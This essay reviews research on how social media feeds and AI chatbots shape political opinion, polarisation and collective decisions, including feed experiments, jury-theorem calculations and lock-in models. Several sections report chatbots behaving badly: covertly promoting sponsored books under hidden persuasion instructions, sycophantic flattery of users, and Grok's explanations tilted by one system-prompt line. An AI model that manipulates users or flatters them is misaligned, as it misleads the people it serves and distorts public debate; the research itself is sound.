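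People who saw 91% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate these one-week shifts with about three years of change in American partisan hostility, which has been growing by less than a degree a year. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up over time.

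The experiment also suggests that hostile posts don't always attract the most attention. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but the flagged ones got no more than moderate political posts. Showing people fewer flagged posts didn't measurably reduce their use of X either, so a platform might be able to make its feed less hostile without people using it much less.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American X users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological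 one had little effect.

This asymmetry probably arises because a ranked feed changes whom people follow. Nature Asia reports that people who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who follows those activists will keep seeing them in a chronological feed. The ranked feed also showed more posts from conservatives and fewer from traditional news outlets.

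*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found that X's ranking still favoured right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning users. That looks more like a general property of the ranking than a result of matching posts to each user's politics. Toxic posts, however, were 80% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one for left-leaning users, with no significant difference for right-leaning users.

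Earlier trials on Facebook and Instagram had found no such effect on opinions. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave some users a chronological feed. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their feelings about the other party did not detectably change. Showing people less content from politically like-minded sources made no detectable difference either. The chronological feed trials removed a ranking that people had already used, and doing that on X also had little effect. These trials may therefore be weak evidence of what happens when someone first gets a ranked feed.

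Trials on individuals can also miss changes in the wider debate. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may give people an incentive to write differently, and a trial that changes a few users' feeds leaves that incentive in place for everyone else. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated a chronological feed for everyone in the Italian Twitter debate between 2018 and 2022. In every month, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of different groups overlapped more. The simulation covers whom people retweet, not what they believe, but it suggests how a feed could separate audiences without measurably changing anyone's opinions.

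Comparing these results directly with the large effects of chatbots in survey experiments would be misleading, because the feed studies mostly followed people through their normal use of a platform, while the survey experiments had people talk with a chatbot meant to persuade them. When researchers tested a quietly persuasive chatbot in ordinary use for eight weeks, its effect was also very small.

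### An argument that no opponent hears

A feed's ranking formula is designed to hold people's attention, not to change what they believe about the minimum wage. It may make both sides angrier as a by-product. A company that wanted to use a feed to turn people against a wage rise would have to find persuasive posts and promote them to people who might scroll past.

The company can instruct a chatbot to persuade users of a particular belief by adding a sentence to the system prompt. The chatbot can then argue against the café owner's own reasons for supporting the rise. If its claims are false or one-sided, no economist or union member can post a correction underneath. It can also give each person a different argument, so the company never has to defend any one version in public. Survey experiments support part of this argument, since conversations changed more minds than written messages did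 and people were poor at noticing false claims.

Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* extends the worry to AI systems with no political goal. If a personalised AI finds and rewrites information to suit each person's tastes and values, people won't even share a filter bubble with others who think like them. Each person would be alone in their own bubble, with nobody else there to point out what was missing.

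Privacy also has the benefit of letting people concede a point to a chatbot without losing face, according to Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026). On social media, a person who admits to being wrong does so in front of an audience, often after an insult. Privacy therefore makes persuasion easier, whether the chatbot is correcting a mistake or spreading one.

A secret campaign would also be hard to hide. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same question thousands of times and compare the answers, which is how researchers found the political tilts of the major models. They would struggle to catch a chatbot this way if it argued for a position only with certain users or late in a long conversation.

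The psychologist Tom Stafford is less worried. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that anyone persuaded in one direction is likely to meet persuasion in the other, especially during an election. He also thinks social media is surely more disruptive. His first point works best for prominent issues. A café owner will hear both sides of a national wage bill from newspapers, customers and campaigners, but perhaps only one side of a dispute about local licensing rules.

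### The case that chatbots bring people together

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides media into two kinds. Diverging media, such as the printing press and social media, give people more varied accounts of the world and drive their beliefs apart. Converging media give people much the same account. His main example of converging media is American network television in the 1960s, when about 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts. With so few competitors, each network gained little by being different.

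Matthews thinks chatbots are converging media because they learn from similar text and behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context. In January 2026, an immigration officer in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good as she was driving away. Elon Musk claimed she had tried to run people over. When X users asked Musk's chatbot, Grok, it contradicted him, and Matthews writes that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Sycophancy is Matthews's main reason to doubt his theory, though he suspects severe cases affect only a minority of users.

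The British philosopher Dan Williams makes a related argument, calling chatbots "a kind of anti-social media", the news site Hvylya reports. He thinks social media shifted influence from experts to ordinary people, and that chatbots will partly reverse this because their answers rely heavily on expert opinion. They can also answer a person's particular doubts at length without getting tired or condescending, which human experts often fail to do. Williams expects an effect only "at the margin". He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would weaken right-wing populism much more than any change in media. Both writers concede that their arguments are speculative.

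The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that training a leading model is so expensive that only a handful of companies can do it. These companies use overlapping data and hire from the same small group of researchers. People may also consult fewer other sources. In March 2025, Google users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the search results.

The history of media is less neat than these theories suggest. The Argument points out that printing also helped to standardise languages and made centralised government possible. A reader responding to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) objected that American radio served many minority tastes, while in Britain the BBC had a legal monopoly until the 1970s. The same technology had different effects under different laws, so the convergence that Matthews and Williams expect may depend on how few companies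 survive and what governments allow them to do.

### Burn-Murdoch's test

John Burn-Murdoch tested the theory for the Financial Times in March 2026, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had language models play users who discussed each topic with the major chatbots several times. Half of the simulated users had no political background, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Hvylya reports that he also used polling data on which parties' supporters prefer which chatbots, so that each chatbot talked to a realistic mix of users.

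Grok nudged users toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the centre-left by a similar amount. Most people moved slightly to one side. Hardliners moved toward the centre whichever chatbot they used, and on average they still did when the chatbot knew their politics.

This experiment simulated changes of opinion and did not measure them in real people. According to the online magazine UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's new position as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the starting position and 20% on the chatbot's answer. If a hardline conservative starts at 10 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the chatbot's answer is at 6, her new position is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6, or 9.2. Any answer below 10 would have moved her toward the centre, so the formula could hardly have given another result for people at the ends of the scale.

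UnHerd also objects to the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch justified it with the British persuasion experiment, which instructed chatbots to change people's minds. An ordinary chatbot answering a question will probably shift people's views much less.

The test still gives some evidence of where chatbots' answers lie, and it shows that the major chatbots did not simply repeat hardliners' views back to them. Burn-Murdoch gave half the users political personas to check for sycophancy, so UnHerd is unfair to accuse him of ignoring it. But the check may have been too gentle. Other researchers had chatbots talk with simulated activists who argued at length, and ChatGPT and Grok moved toward the user's view in most conversations.

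Experiments with real people give the theory some support. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, although mostly on economic decisions rather than partisan ones. Burn-Murdoch is therefore more likely to be right about the direction of the effect than about its size.

Even if chatbots pull people toward the centre, the centre may be wrong. Matthews, who compares chatbots with network television, gives the example of Howard K. Smith, a journalist whom CBS dismissed in 1961 for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble. A chatbot trained on the respectable opinion of 1961 might have nudged its users away from the Freedom Riders' position as too extreme.

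Burn-Murdoch describes the chatbots' answers as both moderate and aligned with experts, but these are different qualities. For example, most economists oppose tariffs, whether or not the average voter does. Experts have no special authority on questions of value, so a chatbot that treats the middle position on them as the informed one favours one set of values over others.

The other half of the comparison, that social media divides people, is also disputed. Burn-Murdoch earlier found that the radical right and left are over-represented among people who post. That shows whose views readers encounter, but not whether readers adopt them. The blog From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) criticizes him for offering no evidence that social media is populist. Platformer's *Three social media narratives we can probably retire* describes a research review that casts doubt on several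 common fears, including filter bubbles and the "rabbit holes" that supposedly lead people to extreme content. On YouTube, for example, people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations.

Williams doubts that ranking algorithms caused the rise of populism. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams (2025) argues that social media mainly removed the gatekeepers who had kept popular beliefs out of public debate. If so, social media did not create those beliefs, and a more moderate technology could reduce them only by persuading the people who hold them.

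### Are chatbot companies paid for accuracy?

The optimistic argument depends on why companies build chatbots. Williams argues that the pursuit of profit through expert-level AI "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Reputational and legal risks also discourage such content. Vox gives the example of a law firm, which won't pay for false summaries of court cases, however entertaining. A social network, by contrast, can profit from a popular falsehood. Vox adds that a company would find it hard to build a model that gives careful answers for work and biased ones for private use, because the same system produces both.

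The political commentator Hanania (2026) expects people to choose the most useful AI model and pay little attention to its politics, as they do with other products. In 2021, conservative influencers promoted a $500 "Freedom Phone" that would supposedly escape censorship by technology companies. It was a rebranded Chinese phone that normally cost $119.

Demand for accurate work gives companies a good reason to make chatbots accurate where customers can check the answers. A lawyer, for example, will eventually discover that a case doesn't exist. But that demand gives companies only a weak reason to be balanced on politics, because a voter may never find out that a chatbot left out the best argument against a wage bill. A company can also earn money in ways that don't require its chatbot to say anything false.

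Chatbots are expensive to run, and companies that once called advertising in chats a "last resort" are now trying out sponsored content. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well such advertising could work. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

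| How people looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

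The chat format alone did not significantly change what people chose. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade, people chose sponsored books at nearly three times the rate they did with the search page, and the labels and warning did not significantly reduce this effect. People choosing at random would have picked sponsored books about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

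People could swap their book for a dollar, and those persuaded by a chatbot were about as likely to keep it as anyone else. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5% more of the people in the persuasion groups took the money.

The book experiment weakens the claim that a company can't bias a chatbot without making it worse. All five models promoted the sponsored books effectively, and people rated the chatbots more highly than the search page. Promoting particular products is evidently much easier than changing a model's whole political outlook, which went wrong with Grok in July 2025. Getting chatbots to favour one policy, or to mention one think tank more often, would be closer to promoting a product. But political views are harder to change than a choice between unfamiliar books, so the 61% figure can't be used to estimate how many votes a sponsored chatbot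 could win.

Subscriptions remove the need for advertisers, but they give companies a reason to keep customers happy. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* calls reinforcing users' beliefs a retention strategy. It cites a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, conducted by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group. Respondents said that conversations with AI were a little over a third as likely as social media to make them doubt their beliefs. Yet 77% wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections.

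The survey result fits a difference between feeds and chatbots. A feed contains posts from people who disagree with the user, even if many of them are hostile, whereas a chatbot user may hear no opposing view without asking for one. But the survey doesn't show that chatbots make people wrongly certain. Someone who learns the correct figure for a wage bill should become more confident, and a feed full of rumours and insults might cause doubt for bad reasons. People may also misjudge what changed their minds.

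People's wish for more challenge is also a poor predictor of what they will reward. When people tried four versions of a chatbot in Naveed and Fain's study, they rated the objective one lowest for respect. Twitter users likewise reacted to political tweets they said they didn't want. A company that trains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did before its sycophantic update in April 2025, risks favoring what people react to over what they say they want, as feeds do.

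Disagreement doesn't have to drive users away, though. Tech and Social Cohesion also describes experiments by Timon Hruschka and Markus Appel, in which chatbots challenged 1,035 Americans on their most deeply held political positions. A version that asked people questions and acknowledged their views made their positions less extreme, improved their feelings about opponents, and made them more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. The experiments don't show whether customers would pay for such a chatbot.

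A company's incentives therefore depend on who its customers are. One that sells mainly to law firms and banks has strong reasons to avoid errors, and its other users benefit because they get the same model. A company that depends on consumers' attention has more reason to flatter them, and Vox warns that a firm losing the competition for business customers might turn to the methods of YouTube and Facebook. Lawsuits could limit this. Matthews expects large payments to people harmed by sycophantic chatbots to push companies away from flattery. That threat is much weaker in politics, because a voter who got a flattering or one-sided answer would have trouble proving harm.

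## How individual influence adds up to a collective effect

Better answers for individuals do not always lead to better decisions by the public. If a chatbot is right more often than the people who consult it, each of them gets more accurate answers by relying on it. But they then share its mistakes, and a vote can't cancel out mistakes that voters share.

### Why a large group can be right

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is likely to be right. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct, such as whether a proposed minimum wage would reduce the number of jobs in a region. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that voters' errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority's chance of being right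 then rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Suppose each voter is right 55% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three such voters is right about 57% of the time, but the majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. On average, 551 of the 1,001 voters are right, and chance usually moves that number by only about 16 in either direction, so it very rarely falls below the 501 needed for a majority.

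A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but it isn't enough to make those votes independent. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people who have never met can make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the theorem that doesn't assume independence. In it, large groups still do better than small ones but are not infallible, because adding voters can't correct an error in evidence that everyone shares.

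### What one shared adviser does

If the 1,001 voters also have a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, each voter might have a 20% chance of adopting its answer and otherwise rely on their own judgement. Each voter would then be right 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 70% = 58% of the time, a small improvement on 55%.

The majority, however, becomes much less reliable. When the chatbot is right, an average of 64% of voters are right (the 20% who follow it, plus 55% of the rest), and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the chatbot is wrong, an average of only 44% of voters are right (55% of those who don't follow it), and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. The majority is therefore right only about as often as the chatbot, 70% of the time.

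The damage becomes severe when a wrong chatbot pulls the share of correct voters below half. If p is a voter's own chance of being right and π is the chance of following the chatbot, this happens when:

(1 − π) × p < ½, which is the same as π > 1 − 1/(2p)

With p at 0.55, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

| Chance of following the chatbot | Each voter is right | The majority of 1,001 is right |
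|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 55.8% | 98% |
| 9.1% | 56.4% | 85% |
| 20% | 58.0% | 70% |
| 100% | 70.0% | 70% |

The change is more abrupt in a larger electorate. With a million voters, the chatbot does practically no harm if each voter has an 8% chance of following it, but at 10% the majority is no more reliable than the chatbot.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, describes a general version of this threshold that also covers voters of differing ability and questions with more than two options. The threshold depends on how well voters judge for themselves, not on how good the adviser is. If voters are right 60% of the time, the threshold is about 17%, but if they are right only 51% of the time, it is 2%. Even a chatbot that was right 95% of the time would, with enough followers, reduce the majority's reliability from 99.9% to 95%.

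The shared influence can produce only a very small correlation between any two votes. Karge shows that this correlation is π² when the adviser is exactly as reliable as the voters, which is less than 0.01 at the 9.1% threshold. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, allowed votes to be correlated but limited their average correlation across the electorate. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that a large society can still reach the correct answer, with a suitable voting rule, if the average covariance between voters (a related measure) becomes small as the population grows. This could happen if people are mainly influenced by a few friends, because each voter is then connected to only a tiny part of the electorate, but it doesn't happen if a fixed share of everyone follows the same chatbot.

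### What the calculation leaves out

The 99.9% figure doesn't describe any real electorate, because voters already share newspapers, parties and broadcasters. If they had all been following a broadcaster that was right 60% of the time, switching to the chatbot would raise the majority's reliability from about 60% to 70%. The result therefore depends on which source people would otherwise have used, and the example doesn't contradict the argument that chatbots could improve public debate by spreading expert opinion. Only about 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information in late 2026, so the share of voters who simply adopt a chatbot's answer is probably well below 9% on most questions.

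The example also assumes a single chatbot. Suppose instead that the 20% of voters who follow a chatbot are split equally among three, which are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors. The majority of the 1,001 voters is then right about 91% of the time, because the three chatbots are rarely all wrong together. If the chatbots always make the same mistakes, the figure falls back to 70%. The number of brands on the market is therefore a poor measure of protection against shared errors.

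Someone could also consult several chatbots. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates that with 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisers disagree with the rest 61% of the time. Disagreement between chatbots therefore doesn't necessarily mean that their majority answer is unreliable. Unanimity can be more misleading, because advisers that share errors are more often unanimously wrong, which looks the same to the user as being unanimously right. The paper cites measurements in which leading models of similar accuracy disagreed on 16–38% of multiple-choice questions, so today's models are neither identical nor independent.

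The voters in the example never talk to each other. If they did, somebody with better information could stop a chatbot's error from spreading, but discussion could also pass the error to people who never use chatbots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar trade-off in any debate, where sharing sources makes people's judgements more alike but gives each person a wider range of information.

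Finally, the theorem requires a correct answer that exists independently of the vote. There is one to the question of whether a wage rise would eliminate jobs, but there may not be one to whether better pay is worth the lost jobs. On a question without a correct answer, a chatbot that moves everyone toward one position changes whose values the result reflects, rather than how accurate the majority is. Condorcet's calculation can't measure that change.

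### Lock-in

The worked example covers a single vote, but over several years a chatbot could also learn from the people it has influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench false beliefs. A café owner might tell a chatbot that a wage rise would destroy jobs. If the company trains the next version on such conversations, the chatbot may become more likely to say the same, and the café owner may take its answer as independent confirmation. Her next conversation then reflects her increased confidence, and the company trains on that too, so the same evidence gets counted repeatedly.

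Qiu and colleagues put this into a mathematical model with one AI and a number of people, who each receive their own noisy evidence about some quantity. Each person gives the AI's belief a certain weight compared with their own, and the AI gives each person's belief a certain weight. The group locks in when:

number of people × weight people give the AI × weight the AI gives each person > 1

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to make everyone increasingly confident in a false value. Below that threshold, the group eventually finds the true one. The researchers note that the weights may shrink as the group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold. The model also assumes that neither side ever notices the double counting.

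They then ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model played people with varied opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that saw and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. This shows that the feedback loop can lead a group to agree on an extreme view. But the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and received no new evidence to contradict it, whereas real people would eventually see evidence such as employment figures.

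The researchers also searched WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for signs of lock-in, using a year of data from about 167,000 users. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts, although one of these results depended on the measure. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, variety again fell after updates, but the result was statistically significant on only two of the six measures.

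Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence, and it is weaker than the simulations suggest. People can change what they ask a chatbot about without changing what they believe. For example, someone who starts using ChatGPT mainly for work may raise fewer moral and political subjects. The data also can't show whether the updated models had learned their opinions from earlier users, which is the essential part of the loop.

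### How varied chatbots' claims are

Measuring the variety of chatbots' answers is easier than measuring its effect on people. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, had 27 models write about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They broke the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then scored variety with a formula that ecologists use for species:

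diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is group i's share of all claims. Four equally common claims score 4. If one of the four makes up 70% and the others 10% each, the score drops to about 2.6, because most readers will encounter the same claim.

The variety in models' output has grown substantially over about three years of releases, in every family tested except Alibaba's Qwen. This counts against the fear that models are steadily narrowing what people can learn. But every model still produced less variety than a collection of ordinary web pages from a Google search, and larger models produced less than smaller ones. Letting a model draw on search results increased variety, but more for topics about the United States than for those about some other countries. For topics tied to a country, the models' knowledge resembled English-language Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language.

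The comparison with search may exaggerate what people lose, because Wright and colleagues used the top 40 web pages and hardly anyone reads that many to answer a question. Someone who normally reads only the first result might see more claims in a chatbot's answer than on that page. The score also counts true and false claims alike, so a model could become less varied by making fewer false claims. For a collective decision, it would be more useful to know how often different chatbots make the same false claim, which this score doesn't measure.

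### When AI edits what people say to each other

AI editing can also carry a model's tilt into people's social media posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues tested this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), using nine models and human-written texts on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve each writer's meaning, and used software to score each text's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after editing.

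The edits were biased even when they left a post on the same side of an issue. Wachter and colleagues report that models tended to push posts toward gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and against atheism and the death penalty. Different companies' models mostly pushed in similar directions, so the edits wouldn't cancel out if people used different brands. A model's own answers didn't always predict the direction of its edits. When asked directly, models expressed a favourable view of atheism, but they tended to edit posts against it.

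To estimate what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence:

new opinion = stubbornness × starting opinion + (1 − stubbornness) × average opinion in friends' posts

Suppose everyone starts at 0.40, stubbornness is 0.3, and AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.80. The first round of edits moves posts from 0.40 to 0.44. Readers shift slightly toward what they see, so their next posts start higher, and AI edits those too. Opinion settles at about 0.476, nearly twice as far from 0.40 as the first edits moved the posts. If stubbornness is only 0.1, it settles at about 0.59, almost five times as far.

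In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with 60% of them using AI to edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the average initial bias, the largest ratio among many settings. The simulations also assumed that those who used AI applied it to every post, and that users' opinions depended only on their starting opinions and each other's posts. The bias in the edits is well established, but the amplification is so far only a prediction.

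The researchers also tested the button on X that asks Grok to explain a post. They used X's published instructions to request context for 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. Of Grok's statements about the posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it, compared with a majority and 4% for the anti-abortion posts. The difference came mainly from one instruction, which told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". Without it, the researchers found no significant bias. A platform could therefore tilt millions of explanations by changing one instruction, even if no user asks Grok for its opinion.

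### What fragmentation would damage

In Condorcet's calculation, fragmentation appears to do little harm. Suppose half of the 1,001 voters use one partisan chatbot, the other half use another, and the two always contradict each other. If each voter again has a 20% chance of following their chatbot, the majority is right about 99.5% of the time, because the followers nearly cancel each other out and the other voters decide. A chatbot that always agreed with its user would change no votes, so the majority would still be right 99.9% of the time.

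The damage appears when people have to argue or bargain. Suppose one chatbot tells café owners that a bill to raise wages would destroy 40,000 jobs, and another tells care workers that it would destroy none. Phasing the increase in slowly is the obvious compromise, but only to someone who thinks some jobs are at risk and that the risk is manageable. Café owners would still expect the job losses, only more slowly, and care workers would see no reason to wait for the raise.

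Mirroring could have this effect even without openly partisan chatbots, since the two groups might use the same chatbot and assume that it gave everyone the same answers. Each side could then accuse the other of ignoring "the AI's" answers. So far, ChatGPT seems to adjust its emphasis and hedging to the user's politics more than it changes the basic facts, and openly partisan chatbots have small audiences, so a complete split over the facts is possible but has not happened.

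The best large-scale evidence of polarisation comes from what people write. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They scored each comment by how closely its vocabulary matched the speeches of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their own side.

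The discussion also became less toxic, by about the difference between a typical comment and one among the mildest 20%. Extreme positions increased while hostility fell, although many researchers had expected the two to rise together.

Wang and colleagues think mirroring explains the polarisation. Comments that appeared to be AI-assisted were more likely to echo the post they replied to. This made people more extreme when they answered their own side and more moderate when they answered the other side, but the first effect was much stronger. The polarisation was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the strongest signs of AI help. Politeness improved more widely, even in comments that seemed to be written without AI, possibly because the tone of the forum changed.

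The researchers couldn't observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from features such as longer comments and more predictable wording. AI-polished prose may also contain more of the formal phrases politicians use, which could make a comment score as more partisan even if its author's opinion hasn't changed. The researchers ran several checks to rule out the November 2022 midterm elections as the cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't exclude everything else that changed. The study is good evidence that political writing in this forum changed, but weaker evidence that its users' beliefs did.

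### Chatbots that speak for the other side

Some experiments have used chatbots to make political opponents dislike each other less. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. The chatbots were told to answer as a typical supporter of the other party.

People were much more willing to talk to these chatbots than to real opponents. Participants chose between a three-minute conversation about immigration and a period of thinking about their own death. On average, they found talking to a real opponent as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death, and talking to the chatbot as unpleasant as 5.1 minutes.

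After ten minutes with the chatbot, people had a more accurate idea of the other party's environmental views and felt 4.3 degrees warmer toward its supporters on a 100-degree scale. Democrats learned more because they started with a much less accurate picture of Republicans. The chatbot exaggerated Republican views, but less than Democrats did. In another of the studies, 67% of people who had talked to such a chatbot chose a conversation with a real opponent over thinking about death, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. Most of the extra warmth disappeared within a week.

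Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. They compared the other groups with the people whose chatbot shared both their party and their view.

When people talked to a member of the other party who agreed with them, the gap between their feelings toward the two parties shrank by about 11%, mainly because they felt warmer toward the other party. When they talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them, the gap shrank by about 7%, but mainly because they felt colder toward their own party. Their positions on the issue didn't change. A month later, nearly all the effects had gone.

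Reducing hostility therefore doesn't require changing anyone's mind about policy, which makes it easier to defend than persuasion. But in the study by Kim and colleagues, the researchers assigned the chatbots to agree or disagree, regardless of what the party's supporters really thought. A Democrat who talked to an agreeable Republican chatbot may have warmed to Republicans because of a false impression of their views. The study by Lira Luttges and colleagues is stronger on this point because it compared people's beliefs with real opinions. Neither study tested ordinary chatbots, which don't normally speak for the user's opponents.

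### Chatbots compared with organised deliberation

Deliberative polls offer a standard for judging whether a chatbot's influence is healthy. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials and let them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the same citizens again. The change in answers shows roughly how public opinion might shift if people had time to consider the subject.

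In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) compared this process with chatbot conversations. They had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six leading models, mostly about proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, while a comparison group chatted about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. The models had no instructions to persuade.

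Conversations with a chatbot tended to shift support for a proposal in the same direction as deliberation had. The travel group showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, which suggests that their ordinary influence shifts public opinion in a common direction. On these subjects, that direction resembled the one people take after hearing balanced evidence and each other's arguments.

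The chatbots did not reproduce another benefit of deliberation, bringing people closer together. On a 0-to-10 scale, the deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the chatbot conversations left it practically unchanged. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be responsible, since a chatbot challenges people less than a fellow citizen who disagrees with them, but they can't confirm this from their data.

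The standard is open to dispute because somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials for a deliberative poll. The comparison also leaves out immigration and other issues on which the facts had changed since the original polls, so it provides little evidence about some of the most divisive subjects. And two processes can change opinions in the same direction for different reasons. A chatbot might win support for a policy with a one-sided argument whose conclusion happens to match that of a fair debate.

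AI can also work with a whole group rather than one person. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024 to draft group statements that help people with differing opinions find common ground. This avoids one danger of private conversations, because everyone sees the same text and can object to it. But AI editors tend to shift writers' opinions, which is a reason for caution. Tsirtsis and colleagues also cite evidence that models can introduce bias when they summarise people's differing views. A small shift in a group statement could matter more than one in a private answer, because the whole group may adopt the statement.

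### Whether agreement is a good sign

A group can agree more and still decide less reliably, so it can be misleading to count closer agreement as an improvement, as many of these studies do. In the worked example, independent voters who are each right 55% of the time split about 55 to 45, and their majority is almost always right. If they all follow the chatbot instead, they agree completely but are wrong 30% of the time.

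Politeness and moderate opinions are also incomplete measures. On Reddit, people became more polite as their stated positions moved apart, so researchers would have found an improvement if they had measured only tone, and harm if they had measured only positions. Taking a more moderate position in a dispute about job losses helps only if the evidence supports that position.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to individuals reasoning their way to agreement, and too little to organised groups that compete for power over many years. People form many of their political views within families, unions, churches and parties. These groups also give the losing side a reason to accept defeat, because it can bargain and may win next time.

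The essay follows the American philosopher John Dewey in describing a "public" as people who recognise that they share a problem and act together to deal with it. One of its examples is the dispute over how an American computer system should allocate donated kidneys. Doctors, patients and donor families had conflicting interests and took about ten years to reach a compromise that most could accept. A chatbot might have drafted a similar compromise in seconds, but the groups would not have negotiated it together and would have had less reason to stand by it.

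Another example is ISAIAH, a coalition of faith and community groups in Minnesota. Its members include Islamic centres, churches, childcare providers and rural white workers, and they keep negotiating their differing interests among themselves. In 2023 they helped pass a large package of social legislation when their allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate. That result depended on members trusting one another enough to stay together when opponents tried to divide them. Moving each member's opinion toward the centre would not have produced it.

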